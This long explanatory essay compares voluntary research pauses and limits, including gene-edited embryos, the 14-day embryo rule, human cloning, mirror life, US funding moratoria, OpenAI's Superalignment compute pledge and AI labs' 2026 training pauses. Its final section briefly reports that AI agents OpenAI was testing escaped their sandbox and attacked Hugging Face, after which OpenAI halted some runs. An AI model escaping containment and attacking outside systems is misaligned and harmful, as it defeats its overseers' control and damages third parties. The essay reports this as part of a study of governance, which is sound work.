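In December 2015, the month of the first summit, the US Congress added a clause to its annual spending law that in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has renewed the clause, often called the Aderholt amendment, every year since.

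The clause works through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose permission a company needs before testing a new treatment on people. Normally a trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Under the clause, the FDA may not spend money on receiving an application that involves a heritable change to a human embryo, and no such application can take effect (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Without the second provision, a company might treat the agency's silence as permission. Privately funded laboratory editing of embryos remains legal (Jewish World Review).

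Unlike the scientists' norm, which applies everywhere and describes what would have to change before clinical use could begin, the clause applies only in the US and contains no such condition, so even perfect safety data would not lift it. A single scientist can break the norm, but the clause stays in force even if a scientist breaks the law. It lapses if Congress leaves it out of one budget.

That nearly happened in 2019, months after the Hong Kong summit. Sanford Bishop, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, removed the clause from the next year's draft bill. Another senior Democrat, Nita Lowey, complained that it stopped the FDA from judging applications on their merits. Both then accepted an amendment restoring it, and Bishop said it could provide safeguards until other committees acted (Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019)). In June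 2026, the House again passed a bill containing the clause.

Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who studies how societies govern science, told Undark that the clause had "held a line" while discussion continued. The clause may be less secure than that suggests. It does not stop a company from working abroad. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restriction, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

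### Iron in the Pacific

Ocean fertilisation has a similar history. Adding iron to some parts of the sea makes plankton grow, and the plankton absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008, countries in the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation, except for small scientific studies in coastal waters. Members of the treaties on dumping waste at sea agreed that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead. Neither decision was legally binding.

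In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, working with the American entrepreneur Russ George, released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. The company hoped to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The public learned of the release in October, and Canadian officials investigated under national law. The following year, members of one of the dumping treaties adopted binding rules for such projects, but a decade later the rules had not taken effect because too few countries had accepted them.

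The company and He Jiankui needed money, a usable technique and a few months without interference, but they did not have to persuade the people who supported the restriction. Both breaches led to calls for stronger rules and did not lead others to abandon restraint.

### Why one breach need not end a norm

A perfect record is a harsh test when many people are able to break a norm. Suppose that 300 laboratories could start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. Over ten years, the probability that none of them does it is:

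0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

A breach is therefore almost certain, even though each laboratory complies 99.9 per cent of the time. If enforcement cut each laboratory's yearly chance of a breach to 1 in 10,000, the probability of no breaches at all would rise to about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an unenforced norm can strongly influence laboratories and still fail to stop all of them.

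The calculation assumes that one laboratory's breach does not affect the others, but the norm's survival depends on how other laboratories respond to a breach. He Jiankui's prison sentence probably made imitation less attractive. However, Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that some people took the absence of reported problems in the twins as evidence that embryo editing was safe. Saha considers long-term follow-up of the children the real test of safety.

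It also helped that other scientists lost little by continuing to wait. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests, the US feared falling behind. No laboratory had a similar reason to follow He Jiankui's experiment with its own, and few patients needed the technique. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involved couples who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Other couples at risk can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without the disorder.

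Enhancement could change this. If some parents could buy taller or more intelligent children, Hurlbut expects that others might reluctantly do the same so that their own don't fall behind. Waiting would then be a disadvantage, as it was for governments that stopped testing bombs. Scientists doubt that editing would work well for traits such as intelligence, which depend on many genes, but parents may pay for it before anyone knows whether it works.

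The pause has lasted about 11 years, with one known violation. It would end by defection if a company openly and repeatedly started pregnancies with edited embryos. At a meeting in California in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months.

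## Why have some limits lasted for decades?

Since 1991, British law has barred scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and no breach is publicly known. American biologists renounced cloning human beings in 1997, and there is still no confirmed human clone. When these limits began, nobody could do what they forbade, so for years researchers gave up almost nothing by observing them. Embryologists reached the 14-day limit in 2016, and by 2026 Britain's fertility regulator and a leading ethics body had both proposed roughly doubling it. Researchers first cloned human embryos in 2013, but hardly anyone seems to want to turn one into a child.

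The 14-day rule has no end date and is law in Britain, so it does not count as a voluntary pause. But scientists in some other countries follow it as guidance, which makes it useful for studying why restraint lasts.

### How two weeks became the limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in 1978. In 1979 the US Ethics Advisory Board, whose closure in 1980 blocked federal funding of IVF research, cautiously supported research on human embryos. One of its conditions was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At the time, scientists found it hard to keep embryos alive at all, and two weeks seemed more than enough, according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*.

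A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same 14-day limit in 1984. On about day 14 or 15, cells heap up at one end of the embryo and form a line called the primitive streak. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, and the committee took this as the point where an individual begins. It also considered later limits, including the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists' suggestion of 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop. Warnock later said that the exact number mattered less than having a limit, and that a limit in days was "a simple matter of counting", as quoted in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017).

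Only voluntary rules governed embryo research in Britain until Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act prohibits licences for keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which is legally presumed to happen no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed. That part of the Act came fully into force on 1 August 1991.

The rule also helped researchers. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council, writes in the 2017 collection that Parliament had to choose between banning all embryo research and allowing some of it. Some members feared experiments on fetuses that could feel pain, and ministers could answer that the bill did not permit them. Scientists gained legal permission for research in the first two weeks by giving up research after day 14, a stage they could not reach anyway.

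According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research uses a version of the 14-day limit, though in some it is only guidance. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that an expert panel in the US endorsed the limit in 1994.

For most of this time the 14-day rule had no practical effect. A background paper in the Nuffield collection says researchers could not keep embryos alive longer than seven to nine days. The lawyer quoted in PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* put the maximum at five or six days and called the limit a "distinctly theoretical question".

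### What changed when embryos reached the limit

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York published a method for keeping embryos alive much longer than before. *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* says the embryos reached 12 to 13 days, while the Nuffield background paper says each laboratory kept at least one alive for 14 days. Both teams then stopped. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that British law required the Cambridge team to stop, while the Rockefeller team was following a norm.

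Scientists and ethicists began to reconsider the rule almost immediately. At a Nuffield Council workshop in December 2016, critics of embryo research complained of a "slippery slope", saying that researchers had accepted a limit while it was out of reach and wanted to move it as soon as it affected them. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments, though this changed no country's law. The society set no new limit, but called for public discussion, after which review committees could consider individual projects where the law and public opinion allowed them.

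In late 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a limit of 28 days, according to the charity PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. One argument for four weeks, given in Montgomery's essay, is that scientists can learn something from miscarried embryos from about day 28 but have almost no direct view of the two weeks before. The existing 14-day limit may also discourage some work that it allows. PET's director, Sarah Norcross, said it puts researchers off projects that come anywhere near day 14.

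On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended letting researchers grow human embryos for up to 30 days, long enough to observe the closing of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. The legal limit remained 14 days because only Parliament can change it.

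Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubted that the rule had ever been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she pointed out that it had restricted scientists very little until they could reach the limit, and then they began asking for more time. The public hears about the benefits of an extension from scientists who would gain from it. Norah Fogarty of King's College London replied that the decision belongs to society, and that researchers need to study the stages at which miscarriages and congenital conditions begin.

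Smajdor is right about the years before 2016, but since then the rule has stopped real experiments. According to a Nuffield Council on Bioethics briefing from June 2026, laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because the embryos would die. Researchers have argued for a change for ten years without openly culturing embryos past the limit. As with the 14-day limit before 2016, most laboratories probably couldn't reach a 30-day limit, so at first it would restrict them less than the present one.

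### Embryo models that never began with an egg

Researchers can now also grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos. The 14-day rule is hard to apply to these embryo models because they are not made by fertilization and can start at a later stage of development. The stem-cell society's guidelines forbid placing the models in a womb but do not apply the 14-day limit to them.

Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, contrasted stem-cell-based embryo models with the 14-day rule, where the arguments on both sides are well known (Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*). The debate continued in 2026, when Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for research on human models (Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*). France was also preparing to update its bioethics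 law, and the update may change how it regulates both models and embryos (Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*).

Embryo models could make the 14-day rule easier to keep, since scientists could study later stages without using real embryos. They could also weaken the rule, because the more closely a model resembles an embryo, the harder it is to explain why only the embryo has to be destroyed on day 14.

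### A five-year promise not to clone people

In February 1997 the world learned of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Scientists in Edinburgh had removed the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep, and used electricity to start it dividing. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off until an advisory commission had reported, according to a RAND summary.

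That September the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, a coalition of 14 scientific societies, announced a voluntary five-year moratorium. FASEB (1997) precisely defined the forbidden act as putting the nucleus of a person's body cell into a human egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then implanting the result to produce a birth. Researchers could still study cloned cells in the laboratory.

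Like the embryologists, FASEB's members gave up very little when they adopted their moratorium, because they did not want to do what it ruled out or could not do it. They hoped to protect work they valued. FASEB's president, Ralph Yount, said the moratorium's main purpose was to reassure Americans that biologists had "no intentions of cloning human beings". He also wanted to keep loosely worded laws from blocking medical research.

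The five years ran out in September 2002. On 27 December, Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group called the Raëlians, announced the birth of a cloned baby. FASEB responded the same day by urging Congress to ban reproductive cloning (*Research Scientists Renew Condemnation of Efforts to Clone Babies*, 2002). Europe's main society of fertility specialists began its own five-year moratorium in 1999 and then extended it a year at a time, according to BioEdge's *CLONING UNETHICAL, FOR THE TIME BEING, SAY IVF EXPERTS*.

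FASEB's promise was announced for five years, but no member is known to have broken it, so the case counts as ongoing after at least 29 years.

### The laws that followed

Britain's 1990 Act forbade replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, a rule that was thought to ban human cloning. However, the scientists who made Dolly had replaced the nucleus of an egg. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made in this way, so the HFEA could not prevent cloning by refusing a licence. Within 19 days Parliament passed a new law with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). Limits written before a technique exists can easily describe the wrong technique, and in this case only a court case exposed the mistake.

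The US never passed a federal ban on cloning, although almost everyone in the debate opposed cloning children. Politicians disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics voted unanimously to recommend a ban on reproductive cloning, but split 10 to 7 over a four-year moratorium on research cloning (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Some bills in Congress would have banned both kinds of cloning and others only reproductive cloning, but none had passed by 2005 (Pew Charitable Trusts). By 2015, 17 states had prohibited reproductive cloning (The New Atlantis, *State Laws on Human Cloning*, 2015). The Food and Drug Administration also claimed authority over reproductive cloning and said it would refuse permission on safety grounds.

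Other countries passed their own laws, including Norway in 2003 and Russia, which imposed a temporary moratorium in 2002. *Variations and voids*, a survey of these laws, also lists countries with none, such as Thailand.

### Why there is no confirmed human clone

Some people tried to clone humans, or said they had. In *Human reproductive cloning*, Greely (2020) writes that two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed to have started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth. Clonaid, the Raëlians' company, claimed 14 cloned children by 2004 but did not allow independent testing. The Food and Drug Administration had already stopped its laboratory in West Virginia, and the company then moved to the Bahamas.

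These people were probably attempting something that did not yet work. Cloned human embryos died after a few divisions, and a South Korean team's 2004 claim to have solved the problem was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon succeeded in 2013, partly by adding caffeine to the fluid in which the cells grew. In 2018 a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys. The group had used about 80 cloned embryos to start six pregnancies, which led to two live births. If humans were similar, one live birth would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* says cloning has proved much harder in humans than in other mammals, so the real numbers could be worse.

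Greely called it "a real mystery" that announcements of plans to clone people stopped just as cloning became more feasible. The law had hardly changed, many countries still had no ban, and there were still people who might want a clone, such as grieving parents and vain billionaires. Greely doubted that the public had simply listened to experts.

Two of the changes Greely describes may explain much of it. In 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn skin cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells. This was a simpler way to make tissue that matches a patient, so fewer laboratories had a reason to practise cloning human embryos. Later, gene editing gave ambitious scientists a more exciting project. He Jiankui could tell parents that editing would protect their children from HIV, while a cloner could offer only a genetic copy, at a high risk of miscarriage and deformity.

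### Does a limit last because it is cheap?

A limit's age can be misleading if nobody could have broken it for most of that time, so it helps to count the years before and after the technique arrived separately. The table also includes the scientists' norm against pregnancies with edited embryos, which began when the editing technique was almost ready.

| Limit | Year proposed or adopted | Technique arrived | Years before | Years since | Known breaches |
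|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day rule | 1979 | 2016 | 37 | 10 | None |
| No cloned children | 1997 | 2013 | 16 | 13 | None confirmed |
| No children from edited embryos | 2015 | About 2015 | 0 | 11 | One experiment, three children |

The 14-day rule is 47 years old, but it has held back experiments for only about ten of those years. Its early history and the timing of the proposals to change it both fit the idea that a limit is easy to keep while research is far from reaching it. AI developers' capability thresholds should be read the same way, since the time before a model reaches a threshold is weak evidence that the developer will respect it.

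Scientists kept to the 14-day rule after 2016, even though it was no longer easy to obey. In Britain, the obvious reason is the law. Even the HFEA, which wants a longer limit, must enforce the current one until Parliament acts. The Rockefeller team, which British law did not bind, stopped too. Embryo researchers everywhere depend on public tolerance, and a laboratory that ignored the best-known rule in the field would strengthen the case of people who want to ban all of its work.

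The law is a weaker explanation for cloning, because somebody determined to clone a child could have gone to a country without a ban, as Clonaid tried to do. Public disgust surely discourages respectable scientists and clinics, but disgust at gene-edited babies was also strong and did not stop He Jiankui. Weak demand fits the evidence better, because it would also discourage people who don't care about the law or their reputation. It can preserve a limit even when people have been able to cross it for years, as it may have done for American nuclear tests since 1992.

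Three cases are too few to settle this, and they differ in more than timing. For example, a fertility clinic could attempt embryo editing more easily than cloning, regardless of when each limit began. But once a technique exists, demand for it seems to matter most. Many embryologists want to work beyond day 14, so that limit now depends on law and on researchers' need for public trust. The ban on cloning children has depended much less on either.

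### Mirror life, a limit set in advance

The newest limit of this kind concerns mirror organisms, which no one has made. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

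In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror one. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might miss it too. The bacterium could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, or fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

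In late 2026, mirror life was still hypothetical. Scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years (Glickstein, 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*), and governments were only beginning to discuss what to do. Some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea.

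Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. Few people want a mirror bacterium, but individual mirror molecules could be useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down more slowly. Better tools for making those molecules would also bring a whole mirror cell closer, so scientists have to decide how far to develop those tools.

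Warnock's committee had an easier task than anyone drafting a ban on mirror organisms, because its 14-day limit on embryo research only requires counting days. A ban on finished mirror organisms would require researchers to give up almost nothing today, but they could still develop nearly every part of one. If the ban also covered those earlier steps, drug developers would have a reason to oppose it long before anyone could build a mirror cell.

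## Do pauses end when the people in charge change?

A change of leader seems to end a pause when the successor disagrees with it and can end it alone. In January 1993 the new US president, Bill Clinton, lifted a funding pause on fetal tissue transplants, four years after government advisers had recommended allowing them. Barack Obama lifted limits on stem-cell funding in 2009, his first year in office. Other restraints have outlasted the leaders who began them. Clinton extended the halt in nuclear testing that began under George H. W. Bush, and the funding pause on risky virus research that began under Obama in 2014 continued for 11 months under Donald Trump.

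A funder imposed both the fetal tissue and the stem-cell restrictions, so neither was a voluntary pause. But one person could end them, so the effect of replacing that person is easy to see.

### The fetal tissue moratorium, 1988 to 1993

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement. In the 1980s researchers hoped to replace those cells with fetal ones, which divide often and are less likely to be rejected. In late 1987 scientists at NIH asked to try this with tissue from elective abortions. Childress writes in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel* that NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, could have approved the experiment himself but referred it to the health department because he expected controversy.

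On 22 March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, stopped federal funding for fetal tissue transplants until outside advisers had answered ten questions, mostly about abortion. NIH appointed a panel of 21, including the ethicist James Childress. Its chair, Arlin Adams, was a retired judge and a Republican who opposed abortion.

The panel members who opposed funding included James Bopp, a lawyer, and James Burtchaell, a theologian. They argued that researchers who regularly collected tissue from abortion clinics became complicit in the abortions, whatever their private views. Burtchaell compared these researchers to a banker who accepts drug traffickers' deposits because the trade will go on anyway. Opponents also feared that some undecided women would choose abortion if they thought it could help a patient. David Bleich, a rabbi, thought this harm outweighed the distant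 and uncertain benefits of an experimental treatment.

Most of the panel replied that surgeons use organs from murder victims without approving of murder. Abortion was legal, and clinics were throwing the tissue away. The panel found no evidence that donating fetal tissue for research had led to more abortions over the previous 30 years. To keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to have an abortion, it proposed that nobody should raise donation until a woman had decided on an abortion, unless she asked. Nobody could pay her for the tissue, and she could not choose who received it. Eleven members went further, at least in part, and argued that even some additional abortions would not settle whether the research was acceptable, since society accepts some deaths when it builds roads and bridges.

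Fletcher reports in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics* that the panel concluded in December 1988, by 18 votes to 3, that federal support was "acceptable public policy" with these safeguards. The closest vote of the ten, 17 to 3 with one abstention, was on whether the woman's consent was enough to use the tissue. The NIH director's standing advisory committee then endorsed the report unanimously and recommended lifting the moratorium.

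By January 1989, when Reagan left office, the department had the advice Windom had asked for. That November the new health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the pause indefinitely. Congress voted to end it, but President Bush vetoed the bill in June 1992. The pause lasted 1,767 days. Clinton lifted it on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office, according to NIH's *Report to Congress* (1999).

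New evidence does little to explain why this pause ended. NIH based its interim guidelines of March 1993 on recommendations from 1988. Nobody yet knew whether the transplants worked. Years later, early results from the first federally funded trial showed some benefit in a subset of patients but none in those over 60. Bush's veto, seven months before Clinton's order, is also good evidence that the pause would have continued if Bush had stayed in office.

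Public and congressional opinion may have been moving against the moratorium anyway. Majorities in both houses had voted to end it, and in June 1993 Congress passed a law permitting the research. But those majorities had failed to override a veto, so the election determined at least when the moratorium ended. The case counts as replacement by rules because guidelines followed within eight weeks, but a change of president caused it.

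### Stem-cell funding, 2001 to 2009

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists obtain them by taking apart an embryo a few days old, and can then keep the cells dividing in the laboratory as a "line". On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to lines that already existed. He twice vetoed bills to loosen the limits. Barack Obama revoked the limits on 9 March 2009, 48 days after becoming president and 2,769 days after Bush announced them.

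The main scientific advance of those years was a way to make cells similar to embryonic stem cells from skin. This gave Obama less reason to lift the limits, and opponents of embryo research argued that nobody needed to destroy embryos any more.

| New president | Restriction | What the new administration did |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, 1989 | Fetal tissue transplants | Extended it indefinitely after ten months |
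| Bill Clinton, 1993 | Fetal tissue transplants | Lifted it after two days |
| George W. Bush, 2001 | Embryonic stem cells | Imposed it after seven months |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | Embryonic stem cells | Lifted it after 48 days |

Reagan's successor came from the same party and kept the fetal tissue moratorium. Both restrictions ended when the other party won the presidency. These four decisions suggest that a new leader's views matter more than the change of leader itself, but they can't establish a general rule, especially since they concern embryos and abortion, which divide the two parties unusually sharply.

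Research continued during both restrictions. Harvard scientists used private money to create new stem-cell lines, which laboratories could not study with federal grants. In November 2004 Californians voted to let their state borrow $3 billion over ten years for stem-cell research, with priority for work on embryonic cells. Private clinics and foreign researchers had also kept transplanting fetal tissue, but NIH later complained that most studies without its support had no control groups and gave inconsistent results. The moratorium may therefore have delayed good evidence about the treatment more than the treatment itself.

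These cases are weak evidence about whether scientists would keep a promise of their own, because the scientists had made none. A president could restart the funding without persuading any laboratory. Nobody has that power in a voluntary pause among many laboratories. The same people led the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses from beginning to end. A pause inside one company is more like the funding cases, because the company's executives decide which teams get money and computer chips, and a new executive can decide differently.

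### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

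This was a promise to do more safety research and did not require OpenAI to stop anything. It resembled a voluntary pause in that no law required it and its value depended on later managers keeping it.

That November, OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. After most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever and other directors who had voted to fire him left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team of about 25 people and moved its work into other research groups, as Goldman (2024) reported on 17 May.

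Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to a fifth of the compute (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it would owe the team 20 over four years. It could provide 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Under the second schedule, the team would get very little compute for three years without OpenAI breaking its promise. If OpenAI's total supply had grown to 1,000 units by the last year, the final 17 would be less than 2 per cent of it.

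In the summer of 2024, five US senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asking whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years. He added that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team.

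The original announcement partly supports Kwon, since it said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute for controlling superintelligence, and described safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as separate. If that ordinary work now counts towards the 20 per cent, the promise has become much easier to keep. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it is keeping the promise. There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise.

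### Did people leave because the promise was failing?

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman. They also said only Sutskever had enough influence to get compute for the team, and he never returned to work after November. This supports turnover as a cause. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which suggests that OpenAI's incentives were a cause, because the company also needed chips for products that earned money.

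A failing promise can also cause turnover. Leike resigned after months of trying to get compute. Campbell left when OpenAI dissolved another safety team, AGI Readiness, at the end of 2024 and offered her no similar work. Co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers had also left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's weakening commitment caused some of these departures, although the dates alone might suggest the reverse.

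Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted to change the research strategy and put more effort into testing models under development than into theoretical methods for controlling future ones. The change could be an honest response to evidence, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had pointed to a result that made the original plan look less useful than it had ten months earlier.

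In the fetal tissue case, the person who had blocked the research left, and a successor with the opposite view reversed the decision. But at OpenAI, Altman was in charge both when the company made the promise and when it dissolved the team. The people who left were those who could argue with him or, in the old board's case, dismiss him. Competition for chips gave the company a reason to neglect the promise, and these departures probably made that easier. Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy under the same chief executive, so a promise can also weaken without any change at the top.

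OpenAI's safety staff changed again in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving in July as the company merged safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders of that work all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company still paused some of its training that August, so losing a head of safety does not by itself make a company unwilling to pause.

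### What can protect a promise from new leaders?

A law is harder to reverse than a president's order. More than 30 years after Congress passed its 1993 law on fetal tissue, NIH ended funding for research with tissue from elective abortions but exempted therapeutic transplants. *The CuRe Trial*, a 2026 paper about an experimental treatment with placental cells, explains that NIH made the exemption because of the 1993 law. But the law only permits NIH to fund transplants and does not require it to. By 2019, NIH had funded no clinical research of this kind for many years.

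Restrictions written into law can outlast a change of president. Since 1996 Congress has barred the health department from paying for research that destroys human embryos, through a clause it renews in each year's spending law. Obama's 2009 order on stem-cell research left that clause in place, so scientists could use federal money to study new stem-cell lines but still not to create them.

A contract could protect a company's promise if it named someone entitled to enforce the promise. The Superalignment team had no such contract. OpenAI's staff contracts made the promise harder to check. Departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, which is partly why Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's shares and would stop enforcing most of these agreements. Founding promises can be hard to enforce too. Elon Musk, an early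 funder, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, but in May 2026 a judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for the company and dismissed the claims (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*).

A named outside overseer has had more success with a narrower promise. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that required its nonprofit foundation to appoint, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the board of the business. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, calls this the bare minimum because only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not on the business's board. Still, the attorney general could easily tell whether OpenAI had complied. A comparable version of the computing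 pledge would commit a fixed amount of compute each quarter and give an auditor access to the company's records.

Overseers who cannot inspect a company's records depend on employees to tell them when a promise is failing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies that colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Whoever is right about the dismissals, overseers with direct access to the records would lose less information when employees leave or keep quiet.

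## How long have AI companies' own pauses lasted?

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for no more than 11 days in September. It also held back its largest planned training run for about a month. Anthropic stopped some training for several weeks over the summer, then delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January 2027. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Before 2026, AI companies had mostly held back finished products while their research went on.

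### Held-back products and an unanswered letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, but released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, and promised to discuss its approach again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy. OpenAI had finished training GPT-2 before announcing it, so the delay was more like the physicists' agreement not to publish fission papers than a pause in research.

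In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its face-recognition service for a year, hoping that Congress would pass rules in the meantime. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice. The ban applied only to customers, so Amazon's engineers could keep improving the software throughout.

Anthropic had a first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back for at least six months, until March 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had feared starting an arms race. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic saw no further reason to wait. Amodei thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months, at a clear cost to the business, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Of the delays on record,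 this is the one most plainly ended by a rival's product, although the account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive and reflects well on the company.

The first prominent call to stop training came on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

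No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 open letter calling for one. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was describing its existing schedule and did not commit to a pause. The recombinant DNA letter of 1974 had worked partly because its signatories could do the experiments they asked others to defer. Few signatories of the 2023 letter ran a laboratory that could have trained the models it covered.

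### OpenAI's two-week stop

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI first stopped running advanced models on its research computers whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected projects one by one to decide which could safely resume.

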